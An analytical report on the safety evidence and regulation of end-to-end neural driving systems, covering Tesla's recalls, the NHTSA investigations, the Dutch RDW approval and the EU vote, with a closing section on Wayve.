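He also criticised the boundary between perception and planning. Like Hu and colleagues, he said it loses information, and added that uncertainty about what the car has detected is hard to pass through the whole system. He illustrated the benefit of removing the boundary with a motorway clip in which a car ahead began to spin. The Tesla was already braking at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane.

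Another reason for the switch is that a single network takes a predictable time to run, while code with many branches takes longer in some scenes than in others. Predictable timing matters because a car must react within a fraction of a second. Elluswamy also said that the approach carries over to other vehicles, places and weather, and that Tesla uses the same technology in its humanoid robot, Optimus.

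The puddle example supports learning how to weigh one inconvenience against another, but not removing every rule. A developer could let a network choose how hard to brake and still use ordinary code to forbid the car from entering an intersection on red. The car would need to read the light reliably, and the developer would have to write exceptions for cases such as a police officer waving traffic through. Elluswamy's argument is strongest for situations with too many exceptions to list, and traffic lights have fewer exceptions than puddles.

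### The rolling stop that Tesla could switch off

A recall in January 2022, two years before version 12, shows the advantages of written code. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a function that let cars pass through an all-way stop, an intersection where every driver must stop, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The function worked only if the driver had enabled it in the settings, the intersection was an all-way stop, the car was travelling below 5.6 mph, the software detected no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists, visibility was sufficient, and every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any of these seven conditions was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

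An engineer could test each condition by setting up an intersection where only that condition failed, such as one where a road had a 35 mph speed limit, and checking that the car stopped. Three of the seven conditions relied on perception, so the function depended on the accuracy of its detectors, but engineers did not have to guess why a car had rolled through.

Tesla introduced the function in October 2020. It met twice in January 2022 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, and decided the day after the second meeting to recall all 53,822 affected cars. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries, and Musk wrote that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). The software had done what its designers intended, so the defect was in the requirement. Tesla released software that disabled the function and said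 it would stay disabled in later releases.

### A full stop as a choice of training data

Version 12 had no rolling-stop function to disable. In Musk's demonstration of August 2023, the car slowed at a stop sign without halting and drove over the painted line. InsideEVs reported Elluswamy as saying that only 0.5% of human drivers actually stop at stop signs, a figure from data Tesla had analysed. The car was running unfinished software and this was one intersection, but the network, which learns from human drivers, had made the kind of rolling stop that Tesla's programmers had removed from the code the year before.

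When engineers can change a network's behavior only through its training data, even a simple legal requirement takes a lot of work to meet. Suppose Tesla has a million clips of people approaching stop signs. At the 0.5% rate, about 5,000 show a full stop and 995,000 a rolling one, so a network trained to imitate them all will mostly roll. To make nine out of ten examples show a full stop, engineers could keep the 5,000 and only about 560 of the others, discarding more than 99% of the clips. Or they could keep every clip and give each full stop about 1,800 times the weight of a rolling one. Tesla has not published the proportions it used, but Musk's description of correcting mistakes with selected video implies a choice of this kind.

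The selected examples can teach the network the wrong reason to stop, a problem that a written rule doesn't have. If most of the drivers who stopped fully did so because another car was crossing, the network may learn to stop for crossing traffic and keep rolling through empty intersections. Elluswamy warned in his 2025 talk about such spurious correlations, which are easy to learn when a network maps two billion input tokens to two output tokens.

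Some traceability remains. Borg and colleagues linked SMIRK's requirements to requirements on its training images, and Tesla could likewise record which mix of clips and which tests it chose because of the rule "stop fully at every stop sign." But while an engineer could read the conditions under which the car was allowed to keep rolling in the function that Tesla recalled in 2022, in version 12 she can only count how often the car stops at the intersections she tests.

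### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened a broader investigation on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The agency drew on complaints from the public, press reports, and the crash reports that manufacturers must file under a standing order.

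| Alleged behaviour with FSD engaged | Complaints | Manufacturer crash reports | Press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved off or drove through on a red light, or misread the light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered an opposing lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight on from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints alleged more than one kind of violation, so the rows can't be added up. Four of the six red-light crashes injured someone. In at least some of the six, the car seems to have stopped fully and then driven on while the light was still red, which suggests that failing to notice the light doesn't fully explain the crashes. NHTSA's main concern is whether such moves are too unexpected for a supervising driver to prevent in time.

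Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA wrote that it understood Tesla had since taken action to address the problem there, but didn't describe the action. Tesla also issued an FSD update in the week the case became public, according to Carrier Management (2025). Whether the action helps at other intersections depends on what Tesla changed. If it corrected a map entry for Joppa, the fault may remain wherever the road layout is similar. If it retrained the network on clips of such layouts, the correction may reach other intersections, but Tesla would need new tests to find out which ones and whether the retraining had changed anything else.

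By 3 December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 press reports. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline was to include how the software had classified the traffic signals, whether the classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the software then planned to do. An engineer follows the same sequence to locate a fault in a modular stack. Tesla may be able to complete the timeline from its network's auxiliary outputs, but if those outputs don't determine the driving, the timeline would not identify the cause. NHTSA also asked about conflicts between what the car indicates to the driver and what it plans to do, and requested Tesla's own account of the causes and failure mechanisms.

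It also requested the number of miles driven each month with FSD engaged. Without that mileage, no one can convert the 58 incidents or 80 reports into a rate or compare them with how often human drivers run red lights.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. In NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla said its keyword searches had returned thousands of irrelevant records, and staff still had 8,313 to read by hand at about 300 a day. For the detailed questions on each incident, it expected to process ten a week. NHTSA moved most of the deadlines to 23 February, and then to 9 March for crash data such as video (Electrek, 2026). In early March, it gave Tesla until 13 April to list the changes it had made to the software. When NHTSA granted a further partial extension on 20 March, more than five months after the case opened, Tesla was still preparing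 some of its answers and NHTSA had published no finding on the cause.

NHTSA has not named the end-to-end design as the cause. Its opening document doesn't discuss the software's architecture, and the investigation covers every version of FSD, including those with hand-written control code. There is also evidence that the older code had similar faults. Fortune (2023) reported that in February 2023, before version 12 was released, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because FSD could behave unsafely around intersections, for example by driving straight on from a turn-only lane or failing to stop completely. In that case, too, Tesla had no single function to switch off. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), NHTSA had raised concerns about four kinds of road environment, and Tesla proposed improvements to the software in response.

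The rolling stop alone therefore makes the difference between the two designs look clearer than it is. Written code can fail in ways that take many changes to correct. But when a coded planner drives straight on from a turn-only lane, an engineer can look for the rule that should have prevented it, and find either an error or that the rule is missing. Tesla says that version 12 and its successors have no such code to search. In the puddle example, Elluswamy praised a car for entering the oncoming lane, while NHTSA is investigating cars that did so without good reason. An end-to-end network relies on the same learned judgement to distinguish the two cases.

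A separate NHTSA investigation concerns sun glare, fog and other conditions that reduce visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and by March 2026 had upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that often precedes a recall decision. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to CarPro's *Feds Upgrade Probe Of Tesla Self-Driving System* (2026). CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reported that Tesla had developed an update for the problem, but that it might have helped in only three of the nine crashes.

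### Self-certification in the United States

Tesla didn't need to present a safety case to anyone before it sent version 12 to customers. NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are performance requirements for vehicles, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. NHTSA describes its role as oversight. It investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to comply, and it can also seek a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect. European authorities, by contrast, must approve a system before it goes on sale.

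The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and contain no test of whether software stops at a red light. A three-year, $5 million project is meant to help develop the first national performance standards for autonomous vehicles, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026). UL 4600 is voluntary and doesn't cover driver assistance. A US manufacturer can therefore replace the driving software in cars it has already sold, and the first outside evidence about the new version will be complaints and crash reports from public roads.

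### Crash statistics from supervised cars

Tesla publishes how many miles its cars travel between crashes with the software engaged, instead of a safety case, and compares this with an average for American driving. The usual objections to the comparison are that Tesla's cars are newer than the average car, their owners choose when to engage the software, and the two figures may count different kinds of crash. The mix of roads can also change the result a great deal, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

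A more basic difficulty is that a human is supervising. If the software makes errors that would cause a crash at a rate of e per mile, and drivers fail to correct a share m of them, the crash rate c is

c = e · m

If cars with the software engaged crash once every million miles, the software might err every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of the errors, or it might err every 100,000 miles and drivers catch 90%. Tesla's crash figures measure how often cars crash with a driver supervising. They can support a claim that a car is safe with an attentive driver, but a company that wants to remove the driver needs to know how often the software errs.

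Counts of how often drivers intervene come closer to measuring the software's own performance than supervised crash rates do. A Fortune article of January 2025 used data from TeslaFSDtracker, where drivers log their trips, to examine Musk's claim that FSD was improving exponentially. In city driving, the distance between critical interventions had risen from 21 miles to 40 with the newer software. The gains on motorways looked larger, but the older figures included builds from before September 2024, when hand-written rules still controlled motorway driving. If the comparison started after the switch to the network, the improvement was much closer to linear. Volunteers judge what counts as critical, many interventions would not have prevented a crash, and the figures predate version 14. Even so, they show how much a supervised crash rate can differ from the performance of the software alone.

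Tesla's internal testing relies heavily on simulation. Elluswamy said in his 2025 talk that evaluation was the hardest of the problems he discussed, because a network can match recorded human driving very well and still drive badly. Tesla therefore trained a second network to generate video for all eight cameras in response to the car's steering and braking. Engineers can run the latest driving network through a scene where an older version failed a year ago. In his example, an older version had passed rather close to a pedestrian, and a newer one began to move over as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a car. Engineers can also alter a recording so that another vehicle cuts across the Tesla's path.

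The simulator gives Tesla closed-loop tests that it can repeat after every retraining, which mileage alone can't provide. But Elluswamy showed only selected clips, gave no pass rates, and did not compare the simulator's predictions with what happened on real roads. Both networks also learn from Tesla's fleet recordings, so the simulator may wrongly render situations the fleet has rarely met, which are also where the driving network is weakest. Outsiders would need to know how often simulated failures match real ones before relying on the results.

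### Robotaxis and the Cybercab

Tesla's robotaxis, which first carried passengers in Austin in June 2025, run the software as automated driving. No attentive driver corrects its errors, so the miles measure the system itself, but the cars have not driven many yet. In October 2026, NHTSA estimated the fleet at about 1,000 cars (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Lambert suspects that the estimate includes registered cars that carry no passengers, because volunteers had counted only a few dozen active ones in June. If each car drove 150 miles a day, 1,000 cars would need five years without a death to cover the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, and 50 cars would need a century.

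NHTSA made its estimate in response to a petition, received on 23 September, alleging that the robotaxis speed through active school zones. The evidence so far is thin, consisting of three social media videos and NHTSA's count of four incidents, with no crashes. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. The allegation is still interesting because a speed limit is among the easiest traffic rules to write in code. Once the software identifies a zone as active, a single line can cap the car's speed. If the petition is right, either the software did not identify the zone as active or nothing enforced the limit.

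On 3 September 2026, Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, to the Austin service. Elluswamy had said that it would use the same neural networks as Tesla's other cars. Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable federal standard, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit of that certification the same day. Tesla could have asked for an exemption instead, as Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox did. Zoox received its approval in July (Stan, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab*, 2026). But an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, and Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that Musk's plans depend on building millions of Cybercabs.

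A week later, NHTSA followed the audit with a Special Order containing 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. One concerns the brake standard, which requires that a driver apply the brakes with "a foot control", something the Cybercab doesn't have. According to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026), NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had attached temporary controls to certify the car and then removed them before delivery. The agency has proposed changing the brake standard for automated vehicles, but the existing rule remains in force until the agency completes the change.

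Tesla asked for eight more weeks, received about four, and answered by the new deadline of 30 October. Rivers (2026) reported on 6 November, in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, that the public filing is one sentence, in which Tesla states that the entire file is confidential business information. The requests that Rivers and Primary Ignition describe concern brakes, mirrors, turn signals, displays and the legal basis for selling the car. None of them is for evidence that the network drives safely, so even a full public answer could leave that question open.

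## The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance in Europe

In the United States, Tesla sent its driving network to customers without asking a regulator first. In the European Union it needed type approval, permission that a public authority gives before sale, so it applied to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. RDW approved the system, which Tesla then called FSD Supervised, on 10 April 2026. Seven weeks later, a set of slides by two RDW officials, *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), explained that end-to-end systems are hard to approve under the existing rules because they may not meet all of UN Regulation 171. Engineers sometimes can't hold these systems to specific limits in practice, and traditional testing, which relies on repeatable results, suits them poorly. The slides discuss end-to-end systems in general and don't name Tesla.

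### Where UN Regulation 171 and end-to-end networks conflict

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, covers Level 2 driver assistance, which it calls driver control assistance systems. It is meant to be neutral between technologies. Its requirements are worded in three ways, depending on how an authority can check them. "The system shall" introduces a requirement the car must always meet, including in every relevant test. "The system shall aim to" introduces one the car should generally meet, although circumstances may prevent it. "The system shall be designed to" introduces one that is hard to check by watching the car, so the authority assesses the design instead, for example by analysing its control strategies.

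Design requirements are the hardest to check in an end-to-end network. An assessor could have read the conditions of Tesla's rolling-stop function, but an end-to-end network has no written control strategy to analyse. One such design requirement concerns traffic law. When the car itself starts a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, the regulation requires that the system "be designed to follow the national traffic rules". The regulation acknowledges that full compliance may not be possible because the rules vary so much between countries, and it relies on the driver to comply where the system does not.

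Requirements that the car must always meet pose a different problem, because a car that sometimes fails can still pass a few tests. If a car handles a staged merge correctly 95% of the time, depending on shadows, glare and the exact position of the other vehicles, it will pass five tests in a row 77% of the time. By the 3/n rule, an authority needs about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the car fails less than 1% of the time, and that covers only one kind of merge. Learned perception makes a modular car's results vary too, but engineers can test its planner separately with inputs they specify.

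### The exemption in Article 39

Article 39 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) allows an authority to approve new technology that conflicts with existing requirements. For approval, the manufacturer must explain why the technology is incompatible with the rules. It must describe the effects on safety and the environment, and the measures that ensure at least the level of protection that the waived requirements provide. It must also present test descriptions and results that prove this equivalence.

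The second condition requires Tesla's system to be as safe as one that obeys the rules, so Tesla didn't have to show that its software drives better than a human. But equivalent safety is hard to define when the waived requirement is a fixed limit. A system that sometimes exceeds the limit can be equally safe only if it is safer in some other respect. An authority needs a common measure to weigh the two, such as injuries per kilometre, but injuries are too rare to measure in a test programme of ordinary size.

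An approval under Article 39 needs authorisation from the European Commission, which puts a draft decision to a committee of member states. Until the Commission authorises it, the national authority can grant a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country, though other member states can choose to accept it. RDW had a precedent in Ford's BlueCruise, which also received an Article 39 approval, but only for hands-off driving on motorways. Tesla's system also works on city streets and country roads.

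### The steps of RDW's assessment

In the assessment Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe, RDW first compares the technology with the current regulation and defines which exemptions it needs. It then reviews the manufacturer's data, studies and test reports, and checks them by verifying the simulation tools, testing on a track and driving on public roads.

RDW also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, which is how the whole organisation finds and handles risks. It assesses the safety concept before the tests and reviews it afterwards. After approval, the manufacturer reports on how the cars perform in service, and RDW examines whether each software update affects the exemptions. The officials advise manufacturers to contact the authority as early as possible, because this strongly affects how long the process takes.

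Regulation 171 already requires an audit, track tests, road tests and monitoring. The slides add a "driving behaviour exam" and a requirement for statistical relevance. They don't define the exam, but they contrast individual test cases with their purpose, which is good performance in real traffic. The exam therefore seems to resemble a human driving test, in which an examiner judges the driving as a whole.

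A driving examiner can pass a learner after less than an hour because people who handle several roundabouts well can usually handle others. Nobody has shown that this holds for a driving network, which may fail at only one of two intersections that look much the same to a person. The demand for statistical relevance partly addresses this problem, since it requires enough driving to support a conclusion about roads the examiner didn't visit. The amount of driving needed depends on what the authority counts.

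### The evidence for the April approval

RDW published a summary of its evidence in June, after the responsible minister answered questions in the Dutch parliament. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the assessment lasted more than 18 months.

| Evidence | Amount |
|---|---|
| RDW's own test runs | More than 1,000 |
| Testing on tracks and public roads | More than 3,000 hours |
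| European driving with FSD Supervised | 1.8 million km |
| Comparison group | The most recent Tesla models without FSD Supervised |
| Reporting after approval | Monthly instead of yearly |
| Driving in the Netherlands since approval | About 24 million km by nearly 40,000 cars |

The testing included busy city traffic and extreme weather. A single car would need to average 600 km/h to cover 1.8 million kilometres in 3,000 hours, so most of that distance presumably comes from Tesla's test cars. RDW says it verified how Tesla collected the data and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics.

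Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, gives a slightly lower distance of 1.6 million kilometres and reports that the assessment covered more than 400 requirements. A thousand test runs spread evenly over 400 requirements would be two or three runs per requirement. One run can cover several requirements, and assessors can check some requirements on paper, but the test runs alone can't show that failures are rare.

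If the failures that matter are injuries, the 1.8 million kilometres (about 1.1 million miles) can't show it either. At the American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about one injury over that distance. Tesla would have needed about three and a half times as much driving, without an injury, to show that its cars match that rate.

The comparison group avoids one flaw in Tesla's American statistics, which compare its cars with much older ones. But RDW has not published who drove the cars in each group, or on which roads. If trained test drivers supervised FSD and ordinary owners drove the other cars, the drivers could account for some of the difference. Test drivers probably catch a larger share of the software's errors than customers do.

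The 24 million kilometres driven since approval are more informative. RDW reports that they passed "without any relevant incidents", a term it doesn't define. It could have used the definition in UNECE's regulation, which is a collision with the system switched on in which someone needed medical assistance or an airbag inflated. At the American injury rate, human drivers would cause about 11 injuries over that distance. A record with no injuries would be good evidence that these cars are reasonably safe with their drivers supervising, even allowing for differences between the two countries' roads. It would be weak evidence about deaths, because the distance is only about a twentieth of what Kalra and Paddock calculated for a death-free test.

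RDW bases its conclusion on driver monitoring. In April it said that continuous strict monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it changed the wording to "at least as safe", which matches the requirement in Article 39, and again cited the monitoring. In both versions, the approval depends largely on a camera that watches the driver, and much less on evidence about how often the network makes mistakes.

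### The safety council's questions

Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions. *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks for evidence that the system makes roads safer than the emergency braking and lane-keeping functions already compulsory in new European cars. It cites American research that found no convincing evidence of such a benefit from driver assistance. It also asks how well the monitoring detects a driver holding a phone, how much longer drivers take to react with their hands off the wheel, and whether RDW tested the system at night and in other countries.

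RDW and ETSC are partly arguing about different comparisons. RDW had to decide whether the system is as safe as driver assistance that meets the regulation, while ETSC wants to know whether drivers are safer with the system than without it. A system could pass RDW's comparison and fail ETSC's if driver assistance in general brings no benefit. But RDW had also claimed publicly that correct use of the system contributes to road safety, and that claim needs the evidence ETSC requested.

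ETSC also asked about misuse "over prolonged use (days, weeks, months)", a question that tests with alert drivers can't answer. UNECE's regulation warns that the better a system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less closely they will watch it. It also says that monitoring can detect physical signs of inattention but can't directly detect whether a driver is thinking about something else. Improving the network could therefore reduce its errors but increase the share that drivers miss.

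ETSC also asked how RDW had dealt with the American investigations into red lights and poor visibility. RDW had already stated in April that the American and European versions use different software and are not comparable. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that faults found in the American version must also exist in the European one, but by the same reasoning, Tesla's American mileage can't serve as evidence for the European version.

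In June ETSC asked other countries' transport ministers who would investigate if something went wrong on their roads, since Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board. RDW gave part of an answer on 1 July, when it told a meeting of national authorities that it would contact a country's authorities about any situation there and discuss it with them (ETSC, 2026).

### Tesla's European studies

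On 7 October 2026, Reuters published an investigation of hundreds of pages of correspondence between Tesla and the regulators of seven European countries. Reuters had seven road-safety researchers examine the method of Tesla's European study. According to UA.News' *Tesla sought to reduce scope of FSD review in the Netherlands*, they criticised the study's small sample and its use of indirect measures, including hard braking, sharp turns, honking and turn signals. In their view, the data don't prove that the system prevents crashes or deaths.

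Tesla had a statistical reason to use such measures, since a developer that has to show statistical relevance within a test programme needs to count events that happen often. If a driver brakes hard once every 500 kilometres, for example, 1.8 million kilometres contain about 3,600 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 3%. The same distance contains about one injury, too few to estimate the injury rate precisely.

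It is hard to show that these events predict crashes. Hard braking may well predict them for human drivers, who often brake hard because they noticed something late, but a network can drive smoothly and still make a dangerous mistake. For example, a car might stop at a red light and then move off too early, as seems to have happened in some of the American crashes. If no other car is coming, the mistake involves no hard braking, no sharp turn and probably no honking, so the measures would record it as good driving. Tesla would need to show that its measures rise and fall with crash rates for this network, and the crash data needed for that are scarce for the same reason as before.

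Reuters had reported in June that Tesla also gave some European regulators misleading American statistics. In one presentation to Swedish officials, Tesla claimed that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. TVN24's *Tesla pod lupą w Europie* explains that Tesla compared crashes in which its cars' airbags inflated with American crashes of all kinds, many much less serious. RDW replied that it doesn't rely on marketing claims or outside statistics, and that it had verified, tested and audited all the data from Tesla's trials. It did not tell Reuters what those data measured.

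The correspondence also shows Tesla trying to reduce the review. In April 2025 the company disputed a bill of €365,000 for five months of work and said it would withhold payment until it received an hourly breakdown for every RDW employee involved. A week later an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority could adjust or reduce its effort. Tesla wanted to submit its own test reports instead of having an inspector present, and RDW proposed observing part of the testing remotely. When Tesla objected to a meeting about software updates, an RDW representative replied that the authority didn't want to go too deeply into technical details. RDW also agreed to give advance notice of specific tests.

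RDW told Reuters that its contact with manufacturers doesn't affect the independence or thoroughness of its assessments. Playtech.ro's *Tesla a făcut presiuni asupra autorităților europene pentru aprobarea conducerii automate* (2026) points out that the investigation does not show that the system is unsafe or that the approval was unlawful. Manufacturers dispute bills, and some negotiation over test arrangements is normal.

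The advance notice and the discussion of updates matter more for a learned driving system than they would for hand-coded software. A developer that knows which manoeuvres an authority will test can add examples of them to the training data, and the car may then do better in the test than elsewhere. The published correspondence contains no sign that Tesla did this, but unannounced tests would rule it out. After an update, RDW's evidence remains valid only if RDW checks the retrained version thoroughly.

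Outsiders can't judge how thorough RDW's assessment was. Popa reports that RDW has kept it confidential since Tesla requested this in 2024, and that the first five countries to accept the Dutch approval did no tests of their own. France, by contrast, began testing two cars in September. According to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla's Autopilot*, the French transport minister expected results before the European vote.

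### The speed margin

The Swedish objection concerned Speed Offset, a setting that lets a driver tell the car to exceed the posted speed limit by a chosen margin. In a letter of 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against European approval unless Tesla removed the function. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the expected safety benefits. Danish and Estonian officials answered that the driver remains responsible, including for the car's speed.

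Carmakers had made a similar argument when a UN working party discussed the regulation in 2023. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, their international association wanted drivers to decide on speed, because a car can misread a sign and some situations are ambiguous. ETSC wanted the car to enforce the limit it had detected unless the driver overrode it with the accelerator. This would have let drivers correct for misread signs while still requiring them to act each time they exceeded the detected limit.

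According to SicurAuto.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026), ETSC reads paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 of the regulation as now forbidding a preset margin that takes the car above the speed limit it has detected. On 3 November, with RDW's approval, Tesla cut the largest margin from 50% to 10% and made it reset to zero whenever the car starts. It also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* describes the cut as a compromise with Germany. The cut lowered the top speed in a 30 km/h zone from 45 km/h to 33 km/h. ETSC maintains that the paragraph also rules out a 10% margin.

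The change is relevant to the RDW officials' claim that engineers sometimes can't hold an end-to-end system to specific limits, because Tesla tightened such a limit within seven months of approval. Speed suits this kind of control because the car measures its own speed, and a few lines of ordinary code can compare it with a set number and reduce the acceleration, however the network arrived at its command. On 16 November Tesla added a similar limit, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. This rule depends only on the car's speed and on sensors inside the car.

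A cap relative to the legal limit is less reliable, because the car must identify the limit correctly. In July the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested the system in Brussels streets with a 30 km/h limit. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches, at an average of 44 km/h, and often displayed the wrong limit. Either the old 50% margin or a limit misread as 50 km/h would explain that average, and SicurAuto.it doesn't report which setting the testers used. Since the November change, the 10% margin allows 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone if the car reads the limit correctly, but 55 km/h if it misreads the limit as 50.

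Other traffic rules can't be enforced with a numerical limit alone. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) cites a video of the car changing lanes across a solid white line on a Dutch road. A programmer could forbid this if the car could reliably detect solid lines, but the car would then wait indefinitely behind a broken-down lorry. The programmer would have to write exceptions, and Tesla adopted a neural network to make the kind of judgement needed to decide when they apply. In Brussels, the car also tried to overtake cyclists in cycle streets. To follow a rule against this, the car would have to recognise when it is in a cycle street.

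In November 2025 Tesla argued that full compliance with Europe's existing rules would make its system unsafe and unusable, according to Fakti.bg's *Tesla се сблъска с поредни пречки за своя автопилот в Европа*. The argument has some force for solid lines but little for the speed margin, which Tesla cut by four-fifths from the original 50% while continuing to offer the system. The original margin was a choice about what to offer drivers, and an authority can refuse such a choice without understanding the network. Authorities could reasonably limit an exemption to rules that need judgement and keep the simple numerical limits in force.

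### The vote on European approval

By early December eleven other member states had accepted the Dutch approval, most recently Italy, which still requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. EU-wide approval requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. The committee discussed the system in June and October without voting. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) reported that the agenda for 15 December gives the system half an hour and, for the first time, lists it "with possible vote". That date still stood on 2 December, according to Grassi's *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre*.

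The twelve states where the system is already legal hold 28.6% of the Union's population, by Tesla Mag's calculation. With Germany, which has said it supports approval, the total reaches 47.1%. Adding France would bring it to 62.4% and 14 states, still one state short. Accepting the Dutch approval doesn't commit a country to vote for it, as Finland's transport agency has said publicly. TechCentral.ie reports that France won't authorise the system in its present form, but Tesla Mag found no public French position on the vote. Even so, ETSC knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected and says the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority.

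A vote in favour would affect more than Tesla, because Article 40 obliges the Commission to propose amending a UN regulation once it has authorised an exemption from it. ETSC objects that evidence nobody outside the process has seen would then shape the rules for every manufacturer. It would prefer to change them openly at the UN, and points to Mercedes-Benz, which designed its MB.Drive Assist Pro to meet, without an exemption, the version of Regulation 171 that applies in the Union from January 2027.

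If the Commission refuses authorisation, the Dutch approval ends six months after the date of the refusal, and the Danish road authority expects the national approvals based on it to end too. A lost committee vote might not start that period immediately, because the draft being voted on would grant authorisation, and under the European Union regulation the six months run from a Commission decision to refuse. The regulation also allows cars built under the provisional approval before it expires to be sold and registered in the countries that accepted it. It doesn't specify what should happen to software that Tesla has already sent to cars on the road and can remove the same way.

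## Wayve's safety evidence for a driver without modules

Like Tesla, Wayve uses an end-to-end network to drive, but it licenses its software to carmakers and taxi services instead of building cars. Alex Kendall co-founded the company in 2017, when most developers still wrote their planning rules by hand. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* (2025) reports that in the company's first demonstration, a car learned to drive in a day from camera footage and a safety driver's occasional corrections. After training on less than 40 hours of driving that employees recorded around Cambridge, the network could drive around the block and respond correctly to traffic lights.

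### Kendall's case for learning over rules

In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Kendall argued that every drive includes something the car has never encountered. That day, a road worker who didn't intend to step into the road had been rolling out material at a pedestrian crossing, and the car had to judge whether it could pass without yielding. Nobody would think to write a rule for that situation. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice-president of AI, told Reuters that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in such situations, while human drivers stay safe by driving more cautiously when they don't know what comes next.

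This is a good argument against relying on rules alone. It supports a network's safety only if the network also becomes more cautious in unfamiliar scenes. Kendall's examples are a car that slows down in fog and one that edges forward at a turn until it can see past whatever is blocking its view. Both are sensible, but fog and blocked views are ordinary driving conditions, and Wayve's training data presumably includes many people doing both. To show that the car is cautious in unfamiliar scenes, Wayve would have to test it on scenes unlike any in the training data.

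Kendall also argues that learning makes it cheaper to expand, because Wayve doesn't have to map each city and write code for its quirks. When the company moved from Britain to the United States, its network needed hundreds of hours of local data to come within 10% of its best performance, and it needed less for Germany. By Kendall's account, measures of safety and comfort were almost the same in every country, while performance at reading signs and following local rules varied more. For example, the network learned to turn right at a red light in America and then had to learn not to in Germany. In hand-written code, a programmer could make that change with one setting per country, but Wayve has to test whether its network ever goes back to turning right on red in Germany.

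Kendall accepts that it was reasonable to call end-to-end networks uninterpretable five or ten years ago, but says engineers now have good tools for understanding them. He calls it naive to expect to trace the behaviour of a complex intelligent machine to a single line of code. He is also sceptical of hybrids, saying that combining a rules-based stack with a learned one can give "the worst of both worlds". Wayve therefore can't argue for safety module by module, and needs evidence about the driving as a whole.

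### Services and contracts in 2026

The only Wayve service open to the public has a human supervisor. Wayve and Uber began offering rides across London, except to and from the airports, in electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es on 3 September 2026 (Wayve, 2026). Transport for London (TfL) approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial, according to Nordqvist's (2026) *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reported that the supervisor briefly took control at an intersection near Big Ben during a demonstration two days before the launch.

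Nissan signed agreements in December 2025 to put Wayve's software into its ProPILOT driver assistance. The first model, the Elgrand people carrier, should go on sale in Japan in the year ending March 2028, and drivers will have to supervise the system. Mercedes-Benz's role is less definite. A 2026 funding announcement on the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan website lists it as an investor, alongside Nissan and Stellantis, and says that cars with Wayve's software will go on sale from 2027, starting with hands-off driver assistance.

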